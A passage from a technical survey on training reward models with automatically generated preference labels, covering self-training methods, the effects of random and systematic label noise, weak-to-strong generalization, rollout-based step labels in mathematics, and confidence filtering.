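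The gain is also smaller when a model performs well with the human labels available. The team gave Llama only a sixteenth of the labels because a quarter already brought it within 2.5 points of its result with all of them, which left little room for improvement. A developer who has 175,000 suitable human labels can expect a much smaller gain from this method.

The smaller 2-billion-parameter Gemma started with a quarter of the labels and rose from 52.4% to 62.5% after self-training, compared with 65.8% for full labelling. It was underconfident before self-training and better calibrated afterwards, which fits the case where hard labels push the gaps in the right direction. But on the benchmark's harder chat questions it scored about 36% before and after, well below chance. The team attributes this to a length bias, because the ordinary chat questions favour long answers and the hard ones favour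 short answers. Full labelling reached only 37.5% on the hard questions, so the true labels did not fix the bias either.

The most surprising result came from PairRM, an existing reward model with 0.4 billion parameters that received no new true labels. Over three rounds, its accuracy rose from 39.8% to 88.9% on safety questions but fell from 53.3% to 43.0% on the hard chat questions. He and colleagues suggest that PairRM's original training lacked safety data and that the unlabelled pairs filled the gap. But unlabelled pairs do not show which response is safer, so PairRM must have generalised from judgements it could already make with confidence.

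The team also used two versions of the Gemma reward model to label data for training a policy with DPO. GPT-4 rated the policy's answers 2.29 out of 10 when it was trained on labels from the SSRM version, and 1.76 when it was trained on labels from the version before self-training. The SSRM version's labels led to the higher score, as expected, but both scores are very low.

He and colleagues name the quality of the first model as the main limitation. If that model is poor, its errors pass into later rounds, and the 0.8 threshold cannot filter out errors the model makes with confidence.

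### Labelling responses that have no partner

SSRM needs two responses to each prompt. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends self-training to single responses and to reward models that score a response differently for each user. A user may have compared only a few dozen pairs, but the developer can generate as many responses as it likes for a shared pool.

A single response has no rival, so the method has to judge it against a fixed threshold, and the arbitrary per-prompt constant in Bradley-Terry scores makes that unreliable. Xu and colleagues give the example of one prompt whose better and worse responses score 101 and 100, and another whose responses score 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, yet the good answer to the second prompt scores far below the bad answer to the first. They therefore add a penalty during training on the labelled pairs,

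penalty = ((r(preferred) + r(rejected)) / 2)²

which pulls the midpoint of every pair towards zero. In the example, perfect centring would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5.

The method then uses each user's labelled comparisons to fit a rising curve that converts a score into the probability that this user would favour the response. It keeps high-probability responses as positive examples and low-probability ones as negative examples, and discards the rest. The same response can therefore be positive for one user and negative for another. As in SSRM, the reward model starts afresh in each round.

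The improvements are modest. On comparisons by real Chatbot Arena users, PerSPL predicted 83.0% of the choices made by users in its training data and 81.0% of those made by new users. LoRe, a personalised method with the same scoring architecture but no unlabelled responses, reached 81.3% and 78.4%. On real users' preferences between summaries, PerSPL beat the best rival by 0.3 to 0.9 points. These comparisons measure the combined effect of the centring penalty and the pseudo-labels.

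### Adding written reasons

GRAM-R² uses much more computation for labelling. Its reward model writes an analysis of the two responses before choosing between them, so it needs training data with written reasons as well as labels. Such data is scarce, so Wang and colleagues first train a separate model to produce the reasons.

This "preference-proving" model starts from Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, and trains on about 40,500 human-labelled comparisons with written feedback from a dataset called HelpSteer3. Its input is a prompt, two responses and the label, and its output is a justification of the label. For each example it writes four candidates, and the team keeps the one with the highest value of

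score = −log P(justification | prompt, responses, label) / log P(justification)

Both logarithms are negative, so the score is at most zero. Suppose a specific justification has a log probability of −60 in context and −120 without it, which gives a score of −0.5. A stock phrase that suits almost any pair might have log probabilities of −60 and −66, which gives a score of about −0.91. The rule therefore favours reasons that depend on the particular responses.

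Training then goes through three stages:

1. The preference-proving model writes reasons for a million pairs that already have labels. The reward model, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, learns to produce the reasons and then the label.
2. The reward model labels new pairs from StackExchange, in three rounds. In each round the team starts with 750,000 pairs, takes a majority vote over several runs, removes examples that are too long or malformed, and keeps the 500,000 most confident labels. The preference-proving model supplies reasons for these labels, and the reward model trains again on everything collected so far.
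3. The reward model gets a final round of tuning on HelpSteer3, with its human-written reasons.

WorldPM also trained on StackExchange, using the site's votes as labels. GRAM-R² does not use these votes as labels, so they would be a convenient outside check on its pseudo-labels.

The finished model scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, compared with 79.2% for a generative reward model and 76.0% for a discriminative one, both trained on the same million labelled pairs. On JudgeBench, another test of pairwise judgement, the three scored 81.0%, 76.9% and 74.4%. The lead over the generative baseline on RM-Bench was about eight points in each of mathematics, code and safety, but only 1.2 points in chat. Some of this lead may come from the final tuning on HelpSteer3, which the paper does not describe for the baselines.

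Two things separate GRAM-R² from its baselines, the extra pairs and the written reasons, and an appendix helps to tell them apart.

| Version of the 8-billion-parameter model | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|
| Generative baseline: labelled pairs only, no reasons | 79.2 |
| Labelled and pseudo-labelled pairs, no reasons | 80.4 |
| Pseudo-labelled pairs with reasons, without the million labelled pairs | 82.6 |
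| Both, but with the reward model's own reasons for the unlabelled pairs | 84.1 |
| Full GRAM-R² | 85.7 |

Adding 1.5 million pseudo-labelled pairs without reasons improved on the baseline by only 1.2 points, while including the reasons added another 5.3. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from the reasoning. The paper nonetheless credits the result to the unlabelled data, which it says allowed the reasoning to scale. The version without the million labelled pairs partly supports this, since it still reached 82.6%. However, if its pseudo-labels came from a model already trained on those pairs, this version still benefited from them indirectly.

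The reasons come from a larger model than the reward model, so the gain might come partly from imitating a stronger model. A smaller experiment suggests that this effect is limited. With 100,000 labelled pairs, reasons from a preference-proving model based on Llama 3.1 8B gave 72.6% on RM-Bench, and reasons from the Qwen3-14B version gave 74.3%. Simply prompting GPT-4o for the reasons gave only 64.7%, so training the model that generates them mattered much more than its size.

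A weakness of the design is that the preference-proving model receives the label before it writes, so if the label is wrong, it has to argue for the wrong answer. The rule checks remove reasons that are missing, too long or badly formatted, but a fluent argument for a wrong label would pass them. The main defences against wrong labels are the majority vote and the confidence cut, and both rely on the judgement of the model that made the label.

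He and colleagues applied self-training to reward models in 2024 with SSRM, and they cite earlier uses of self-training in preference learning, mostly for vision and robotics. Wang and colleagues believe GRAM-R² is the first work to apply self-training to reward models, but its new contribution is self-training with written reasons.

### Votes across samples and over time

A majority vote is a simple way to use extra computation, but it is fragile when the model keeps training on the result, because training on a mistaken majority makes the next vote more lopsided in favour of the same mistake. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, try to prevent this by taking earlier votes into account when setting the current label.

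Their generative reward model writes a critique of two responses and then gives a verdict, −1 for the first response or 1 for the second. For each pair it produces eight critiques with verdicts. The pseudo-label is

label = sign(average of the current verdicts + average of the pair's past labels)

Suppose five of the eight verdicts now favour the first response, giving an average of −0.25, but three of the four past labels favoured the second, giving an average of 0.5. The sum is 0.25, so the label still favours the second response. If the two averages sum to zero, the pair gets no label.

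The reward model then trains by reinforcement learning with GRPO, acting as the policy in this step. A verdict gets a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and −1 otherwise. Critiques that match the label and closely resemble the other critiques of the same pair get a further 0.1.

Majority voting has another form of the zero-gradient problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the verdict part of the reward contributes no gradient when all eight verdicts agree. The model can therefore learn from majority voting only on pairs where its own samples disagree.

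Liang and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on five benchmarks. All the versions in the table except the first train with GRPO.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9 |
| Current majority vote as the label | 71.7 |
| True human labels | 72.5 |
| Current and past votes | 72.2 |
| Current and past votes, with the critique bonus | 73.5 |
| Current votes only, with the critique bonus | 70.4 |

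The full method beat training on true labels by a point, even though pseudo-labels can't be more accurate than true ones. At this model size, the gain came from the critique bonus, which the true-label version lacked. Without the bonus, the pseudo-labels gave 72.2%, slightly below the true labels. With the 4-billion-parameter model, however, the pseudo-labels alone beat the true ones by 0.5 points. The memory of past labels mattered most. Without it, the version with the bonus scored below the untrained model.

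ConsistRM also reduced position bias. When a judgement counted as correct only if it was right with the responses in both orders, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.9% on two benchmarks before training, 61.3% after training on true labels and 65.2% with ConsistRM. Rewarding consistency may correct this bias better than rewarding correct answers, since a model can give the right verdict in one order but change it when the responses are swapped.

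The team used human labels to choose the training data, although the paper presents the method as needing none. The pairs came from HelpSteer3, and the team first removed every pair on which all eight verdicts matched the human label. This left 12,098 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. A developer with unlabelled data could remove the pairs with unanimous verdicts, but could not tell which of those verdicts were correct.

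### A different model as the labeller

The zero-gradient argument does not apply when the labels come from another model, because they can contain information that the reward model lacks. Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) uses such labels on a large scale. According to Liang and colleagues, language models curate its dataset, SynPref-40M, automatically, guided by an initial set of human annotations. In Xu and colleagues' tests on Chatbot Arena, Skywork-Reward-V2 correctly predicted 80.3% of the choices made by users in PerSPL's training data, only 2.7 percentage points less than PerSPL, which used each user's own history.

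*CMI-RewardBench* (Ma, Xia and colleagues, 2026) follows the two-stage recipe almost exactly to train a reward model for generated music, and includes the most detailed tests of the pseudo-labels. The model gives each piece one score for musicality and another for how well it follows the instructions, which can include a description, lyrics and a reference recording. Only a small network on top of the frozen audio and text encoders is trained.

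The labeller is Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model that accepts audio. It compared about 130,000 pairs of recordings, each in both orders, and the team kept the roughly 110,000 pairs for which it preferred the same recording both times. The team trained the reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and then on 6,647 human judgements. The table compares both stages together with each stage alone. The PAM and MusicEval figures are rank correlations with human ratings, and the other two are percentages of human choices predicted correctly. CMI-Pref is the team's own test set of 500 pairs.

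| Training | PAM | MusicEval | Music Arena (%) | CMI-Pref (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels only | 0.39 | 0.51 | 64.3 | 71.1 |
| Human judgements only | 0.26 | 0.50 | 71.3 | 72.2 |
| Pseudo-labels, then human judgements | 0.55 | 0.83 | 73.4 | 76.1 |

The full recipe did best on every test, most clearly on the two sets of ratings. Its leads on the other two tests are less certain because the margins of error are large. With 500 pairs, an accuracy of about 75% has a margin of nearly four points either way, and with Music Arena's 1,340 pairs the margin is more than two.

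The reward model also did better than its labeller. On musicality in CMI-Pref, Qwen3-Omni matched human judgements 60.4% of the time, while the reward model trained only on its labels matched them 70.8%. Removing the verdicts that changed with the order probably helped, and the frozen encoders, which come from a model built for music, may have supplied information about music that Qwen3-Omni lacked.

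The benefit of the first stage depended on how it was run. When the team trained on hard pseudo-labels until the loss stopped improving and then tuned on human judgements, the model scored 75.2% for musicality and 71.0% for following instructions, compared with 75.0% and 69.3% from human judgements alone. During the first stage, the loss on real human choices had climbed above 1.2, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so the model was making wrong predictions with great confidence. The team then used label smoothing, which softened the targets to 0.9 and 0.1, and stopped the first stage after about one and a half passes, which raised the tuned model's scores to 77.8% and 74.0%. The softer targets were probably the more important change, because with them the accuracy stayed within about a point from 2,000 to 20,000 training steps.

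Ma and colleagues next varied the number of pseudo-labels, then tuned each model on about 3,500 human comparisons. A pass over a smaller set takes fewer steps, so they ran the test twice, once with the same number of passes over each set and once with the same number of steps. The figures below are accuracies on CMI-Pref, averaged over the two scores.

| Pseudo-labelled pairs | Before tuning, equal passes (%) | After tuning, equal passes (%) | After tuning, equal steps (%) |
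|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| 4,000 | 58.2 | 69.5 | 71.9 |
| 8,000 | 64.0 | 72.1 | 73.1 |
| 16,000 | 60.5 | 72.7 | 72.1 |
| 32,000 | 64.6 | 74.1 | 73.1 |
| 64,000 | 71.1 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| 110,000 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 73.8 |

Pre-training on up to 16,000 pseudo-labels brought little or no benefit after tuning. Results were best at 64,000, and the drop beyond that is small enough to be due to chance. As a rule of thumb, the team suggests using more than ten times as many pseudo-labels as human labels, which here means more than about 35,000 pseudo-labels. The results in the table fit that rule, but the differences are so small that a ratio of five or twenty would fit about as well.

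The choice of labeller had a fairly modest effect. The team replaced some of the Qwen3-Omni data with data from Google's Gemini, giving a mixture of 70,000 Qwen3-Omni labels and 40,000 Gemini labels. With softened targets, the mixture raised accuracy on CMI-Pref from 75.6% to 77.5% and on Music Arena from 70.1% to 70.7%, but lowered the correlation on PAM from 0.53 to 0.45. With hard targets, the mixture did about as well as Qwen3-Omni's labels alone did with softened targets. This may be because disagreement between two labellers on similar pairs has much the same effect as softening the targets.

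Before tuning, the reward model agreed with Qwen3-Omni on about 80% of the test pairs when trained on Qwen3-Omni's labels alone, and on about 66% when trained on the mixture. This large difference had little effect on the final accuracy. Tuning on human judgements cut the model's agreement with Qwen3-Omni on musicality from 80.6% to 63.7%.

The reward model may have retained, even after tuning, the labeller's tendency to prefer the same recording for musicality and for following instructions. Qwen3-Omni, the labeller, did so in 91% of pairs, while people did so in about 82%. The finished reward model's two scores still had a rank correlation of about 0.85, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not fully separate a piece that sounds good from one that does what the user asked.

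## What label errors do to a reward model

Labelling errors can average out in training or persist in the reward model, depending more on whether the model can predict them from the content of the example than on the error rate.

### Random flips

Suppose that people prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that a fault in the labelling swaps the label with probability e, whatever the pair contains. The label names A if A won and no swap happened, or if B won and a swap did happen:

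P(label names A) = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

Suppose A is preferred to B with probability p, and each label is flipped with probability e. The labels then favour A with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e. With enough data, Bradley-Terry training moves the model's prediction to this figure instead of to p. If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, the model learns 0.74. The score gap is log(probability / (1 − probability)), so it shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but A still scores higher than B. Every pair keeps its correct order as long as e is below one half. At one half the labels carry no information, and above it the model learns the reverse order.

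Larger gaps shrink by a greater proportion. When people prefer A only 60% of the time, the gap falls from 0.41 to 0.24, a loss of about two fifths, while the larger gap above lost more than half. No gap can exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, however clear the true preference. Developers sometimes accept this shrinkage deliberately by using label smoothing, which changes the expected loss exactly as random flips do. GRAM's smoothing value of 0.1 therefore amounts to training with 10% random label noise.

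The formula treats each pair separately, but a reward model has to give each response a single score. If the true gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 2.20, the gap between A and C is 4.39. Label flips at a rate of 0.2 would turn these gaps into 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. No set of scores fits all three, because the first two add up to 2.09, not 1.34. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise, though with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair they still rank A above B and B above C.

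Random label noise increases the amount of data needed. Flipping each label with probability e multiplies every preference probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2e, while individual labels vary about as much as before. When two responses are almost equally preferred, reaching the same certainty about their order therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45. Automatic labels are cheap enough that a developer can often afford the extra ones.

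### Errors that follow a feature

A labeller that favours long answers might pick the wrong answer 70% of the time when it is the longer one. A reward model trained on those labels learns a score gap, right minus wrong, of log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, so it scores the wrong answer higher. More labels of this kind make the model more certain of the wrong order. The 95% range for the gap is about −1.3 to −0.4 with 100 labels and −0.89 to −0.80 with 10,000.

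This can be invisible in the overall error rate. Suppose the wrong answer is longer in a fifth of all pairs, and the labeller mislabels 70% of those pairs and 7.5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 20%, the same as in the random example. But with unlimited data, a reward model trained on labels with random errors would rank every pair correctly, while one trained on labels with length-dependent errors would rank a fifth of them wrongly.

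This assumes that the reward model can detect length. If it could not detect length or anything correlated with it, it could not tell the two groups of pairs apart, so it would learn from a uniform 20% error rate and get the order right. Whether an error is systematic therefore depends partly on the reward model. A model learns the majority label among pairs it cannot tell apart, so it corrects its teacher's errors wherever the teacher is right on most of those pairs. But length is very easy for a language model to detect, as the forum-trained models showed early in their training.

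Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, write the general case with an error probability ρ(x) that can differ for every input x. The expected training loss on that input is

(1 − ρ(x)) · (loss against the true label) + ρ(x) · (loss against the wrong label)

Label noise is called instance-dependent when the probability of a wrong label, ρ(x), can depend on the example x. Random flips are the special case in which ρ(x) is the same for every example. Where ρ(x) is above one half, the wrong label outweighs the correct one, and training pulls the model towards it.

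Label error rates that vary between prompts can distort a reward model's scores even when it still ranks the answers correctly. Suppose people prefer the better answer 90% of the time on two prompts, but 5% of the labels are wrong on the easy prompt and 40% on the hard one. The learned score gap between the better and worse answers is 1.82 on the easy prompt and only 0.32 on the hard one, so a policy earns little extra reward for improving on the hard prompt.

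### How noisy public preference data is

Pan and colleagues also estimated how many labels in five public preference datasets are wrong. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Examples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
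| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |

The range of noise rates is so wide that a typical rate would mean little. Human labels are not reliably cleaner than machine labels, since the datasets with the lowest and highest rates both involve people. SHP's labels are automatic because they come from Reddit votes.

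These figures are uncertain because nobody checked the flagged examples by hand. A flag means that a model's prediction differed from the label, which can happen because the label is wrong, the model is wrong or the two answers were close in quality. The method is also worst at catching the most damaging errors. If a model has learned to favour longer answers, its prediction will match a label that wrongly favours the longer answer, so the method won't flag the error.

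The format of the data may explain part of the range. Pan and colleagues score responses one at a time, and the three datasets with low estimates contain ratings of single responses. HH-RLHF, the public release of Bai and colleagues' comparisons, records only which of two responses a rater preferred. The better of two bad responses could look mislabelled when a model judges it alone.

Other evidence on HH-RLHF suggests a somewhat lower figure. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites earlier work that puts the dataset's noise at about 25–30%. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters allows another rough estimate. If both groups made independent errors at the same rate e, they would agree on a share (1 − e)² + e² of pairs, so 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 25%. If the researchers were always right,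 the raters' error rate would be 37%. All these estimates are below one half, so a reward model could still recover the right order if the errors were random.

The estimated error rate for SHP, 47.8%, is almost too high to take literally. By the rule given earlier, random flips at that rate would make its 355,456 labels about as useful as 700 clean ones. Many of the labels counted as errors are probably close calls, on which readers' votes could easily have gone the other way, so it would be misleading to call them all errors.

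Errors probably cluster on hard prompts. Pan and colleagues state that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement, but they do not measure this, and their experiments flip labels at fixed rates regardless of the prompt. Labels for steps in mathematical solutions, discussed below, provide better evidence because people can check which steps are right.

### How much noise the theory allows

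Im and Li prove how much random noise preference training can tolerate with DPO and related losses. Their results don't cover separate reward models, but the DPO loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss used to train them. The results are therefore probably a fair guide to reward models too, though this is an extrapolation.

They picture each example as a point on a high-dimensional sphere, given by the language model's internal representation of it. The points form two clusters, one for each correct choice. A number γ measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated, and the angle between the cluster centres measures how far apart they are. The guarantee applies if the clusters are far enough apart, training stops after a limited number of steps, and the flip rate ε satisfies

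ε ≤ 1/2 − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) )

where N is the number of examples and O(·) hides a constant. The share of new examples that the model gets wrong is then, with high probability, at most

c · exp( −dγ² / (5(2 + γ)) )

where d is the dimension of the representation and c is another constant.

As N grows, the noise rate this result permits approaches one half, which agrees with the simple derivation for random flips. Once the noise is below the limit, the error bound depends only on the geometry, not on the noise rate. With 512 dimensions, the exponential part of the bound is about 0.00004 when γ is 1/2 but 0.47 when γ is 1/8, so the guarantee is close to worthless for loosely concentrated data. In such cases, the number of examples needed to tolerate a given flip rate grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

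The same pattern appeared when Im and Li trained Llama models on statements expressing particular traits, with up to half the labels flipped. Accuracy on one trait, a desire to remove safety precautions, soon began to fall almost linearly as the noise increased. Accuracy on another, a willingness to make "acausal trades" (deals between parties that cannot communicate), held steady up to a higher noise rate. In the 8-billion-parameter base model, the distance between the two clusters was 5.1 for the first trait and 18.3 for the second. A 3-billion-parameter model separated both traits less well and was more sensitive to noise, so labels that are clean enough for one model can be too noisy for another.

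In a remark, Im and Li suggest that the theorem would also cover error rates that differ between examples, with the average rate in place of ε. That seems too strong if the rates depend on something the model can learn. In the length example, the average error rate was 20%, well below one half, but the errors were concentrated on the pairs where the wrong answer was longer. Their remark relies on controlling the number of flipped labels, but the damage in that example comes from which labels are flipped.

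A different theoretical result concerns how clear the preferences are. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study regret, which is the true reward lost by choosing the response that the learned reward model ranks first. They describe the clarity of preferences with a number α between 0 and 1. A high α means that the best response seldom comes close to tying with another. Their bound is

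regret ≤ constant · (squared error of the reward model)^(1/(3 − 2α))

If the squared error is 0.001, the second factor is 0.1 when α is 0 and approaches 0.001 as α approaches 1. The same error in the scores therefore matters far less when the best response has a clear lead, because the scores can be somewhat wrong without changing which response comes first.

Luo and colleagues then corrupted comparisons in a small simulation with known true rewards. They trained a neural network on 16,384 comparisons between two options. In 10% to 80% of the comparisons, they replaced the true probability of each outcome with a random one between 0.4 and 0.6. As corruption increased, regret on clean test data rose and varied more from run to run.

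The simulation's design suggests that the extra regret under heavy noise comes from having too little information rather than from learning the wrong preferences. The replacement probabilities average one half, so corrupting a share m of the comparisons has the same average effect as random flips at a rate of m/2. Even the highest level, 80%, corresponds to a flip rate of 40%, which preserves the right order. But at that level, the 16,384 comparisons carry roughly as much information as 650 clean ones. More data of the same kind should therefore reduce the regret, unlike in the length example.

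A reward model trained on clean labels can still generalise poorly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) argues that a reward model generalises well only if it learns large score gaps and its training comparisons connect properly to the test comparisons. The paper tests this by training a simple scoring layer on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, including HH-RLHF and SHP, and evaluating it on UltraFeedback. The connection between training and test comparisons helped explain differences in accuracy that the score gaps did not. Random noise shrinks the gaps. A large automatically labelled dataset may make up for this by covering more kinds of comparison, but only if they resemble those the reward model is later used on.

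### Learning from a weaker labeller

Errors in pseudo-labels reflect the particular weaknesses of the model that produced them, unlike the random label flips that are convenient for theory. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when a model learns from labels produced by a much weaker one. The OpenAI work was meant as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, but it is also directly relevant to reward pre-training.

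They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on true labels, as a ceiling. The main measure was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − labeller) / (ceiling − labeller)

If the labeller scored 60%, the student 65% and the ceiling 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) would be 25%. A student that matched its labeller would have a PGR of zero.

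Students nearly always beat their labellers, but the margin varied widely by task. On 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak labellers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered close to none of it with the weakest labellers, but could recover more than 40% when student and labeller were closer in size. On the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, they usually recovered about 10%, and almost never more than 20%.

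That result is discouraging for the two-stage recipe, since reward modelling was the task on which students corrected their labellers' errors least. One possible reason is that a pretrained model already represents sentiment clearly, but not what makes one chatbot answer better than another, so weak labels have less existing knowledge to draw out. Consistent with this explanation, the change that helped reward modelling most was first training the student on text without preference labels, much as GRAM does.

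The students must also have copied some of the labeller's errors, because their rate of agreement with it was often noticeably higher than its own accuracy. When the student was much larger than its labeller, its true accuracy on reward modelling often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding that point required true labels. Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should imitate the labeller perfectly and have a PGR of zero. Ma and colleagues similarly found that their music model did better when they stopped the pseudo-label stage early.

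Larger students copied fewer of the labeller's mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that one pretrained model's errors are hard for another to fit with limited data. Their first experiments with different kinds of error support this, since students improved more on their labeller when its errors were harder to imitate. The same condition held in the length example, where a model could correct only the errors it was unable to predict. Errors that follow length or formatting are therefore a concern, because a student of any size can imitate them easily.

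*Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) argues against relying on accuracy on human labels as the measure, because those labels are noisy too. On pairs where a weak language model disagreed with the human choice, a gold reward model scored the weak model's choice higher nearly half the time. The paper also reports that policies trained on the weak model's feedback could match or beat those trained on human feedback.

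Random errors in the test labels cannot explain the low performance gap recovered (PGR). If a fraction e of the labels were flipped at random, every measured accuracy a would become (1 − 2e)a + e, which shrinks the top and bottom of the PGR fraction by the same factor and leaves PGR unchanged. Systematic human errors could explain some of it. The ceiling model trains on human judgements from the same source as the test, so it can learn the raters' errors and be marked correct for repeating them, while the student has less chance to do so. Judging with a gold reward model could also skew the results, since it may share some of the weak model's biases.

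More recent papers examine whether a student keeps its advantage on unfamiliar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a weak reward model supplies hard pseudo-labels for the strong model's training, so a near tie counts as much as a clear win. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies the three-model comparison of Burns and colleagues to scalar reward models and looks at changes in the preferences themselves. As its title suggests, improvement on familiar comparisons is not enough to show that the student has learned something general.

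### Step labels in mathematics

Mathematics is one of the few fields where researchers can compare automatic labels with the truth, because people can check each step of a solution. A process reward model scores each step, so its developers need to know which steps are correct. Labelling them by hand is slow and very expensive. A common automatic method, the rollout, has a language model continue the solution several times from a given step and counts how many continuations reach the known final answer.

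For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's Qwen team collected about 500,000 problems with known answers, generated six to eight solutions to each, and ran eight continuations from every step. With hard labels, a step counted as correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer, while with soft labels, its score was the share of continuations that did. The team discarded everything after the first step labelled wrong.

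A rollout measures the chance of finishing well from a given point, not whether the last step was correct. Suppose the continuing model recovers from a particular mistake, or reaches the right answer by luck, 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so the wrong step will probably be labelled correct. Sound steps can also be labelled wrong. If a problem is so hard that the model finishes correctly from a sound step only 10% of the time, all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time.

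A stricter rule would reject more wrong steps but also more right ones. Requiring more successful continuations made the resulting reward models worse, so the lenient rule was the best available. Soft labels did not avoid the problem either, and before filtering they performed about as well as hard labels.

Zhang and colleagues compared three sources of step labels: rollouts, a language model acting as judge, and people. The rollout and judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions. They also trained on Math-Shepherd, an existing public set of rollout labels. In ProcessBench, the main test, a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, so a model cannot do well by approving everything. The four problem sets run roughly from school mathematics on the left to olympiad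 level on the right. The last column gives the share of problems solved, averaged over seven other benchmarks, when the reward model picks one of eight solutions.

| Source of step labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | ProcessBench average | Best-of-8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Rollouts (Qwen team) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
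| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The reward model trained on human labels had the best ProcessBench average, although it had the least training data and its labels covered only problems from MATH. On the easiest problems, however, the model trained on labels from the Qwen team's rollouts scored about six points higher. On OlympiadBench, it scored less than half as much as the model trained on human labels. It had more than three times as many labels, but they did not make up for labelling errors that become worse on hard problems.

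The two sets of rollout labels also led to different failures. On OlympiadBench, the reward model trained on the Qwen team's rollouts approved only 41% of correct solutions, compared with 87% for the one trained on human labels. This would be expected if the rollouts had often marked sound steps on hard problems as wrong. The model trained on Math-Shepherd labels approved 94% of correct solutions but found the error in only 7% of flawed ones, so it had apparently learned to accept nearly every solution.

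Manual checks support the idea that errors cluster on hard problems. People inspected the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers and found a wrong step in a substantial share of them, and that share grew with the difficulty of the problem. Rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step in only about 40% of the solutions, so at least one of them was wrong on the rest.

The judge's labels also had limits. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, averaged 61.2 on ProcessBench, while the 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on its labels reached 46.5. Unlike the music reward model, this one did not outperform the source of its labels, perhaps because it was about a tenth of the judge's size.

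The methods ranked differently on best-of-8. The Qwen team's rollouts came first and human labels third, although the scores were close and none matched a majority vote over the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. Best-of-8 counts only the final answer, and rollouts measure the chance of reaching a correct one. A reward model that marks down a correct answer because of a flawed step gains nothing on this test and may score lower. The reward model trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of ProcessBench solutions with a correct answer but a wrong step, while the one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollouts found it in 3.8%.

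## Filtering and correcting automatic labels

A developer who suspects that many automatic labels are wrong can discard the doubtful ones, change the training loss so that wrong labels do less damage, or pay for some true labels and use them to correct the rest. Each remedy works only for certain kinds of error.

### Confidence filtering

A confidence filter keeps only the labels that the labelling model gave a high probability, as SSRM does with its threshold of 0.8. This assumes that the model is wrong less often when it is confident.

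In an invented example, a model labels 100,000 preference pairs and gets 25,000 wrong. Discarding the labels with low confidence leaves 40,000, of which 3,200 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 25% to 8%. This removes 21,800 errors but also 38,200 correct labels, slightly more than half of the correct ones.

If the errors are random, filtering helps less than the fall in the error rate suggests. By the earlier rule for random flips, the full set is worth roughly 25,000 clean labels and the filtered set 28,200. The discarded labels, 36% of which are wrong, would still be worth about 4,500 clean labels, so giving them a low weight would be better than dropping them.

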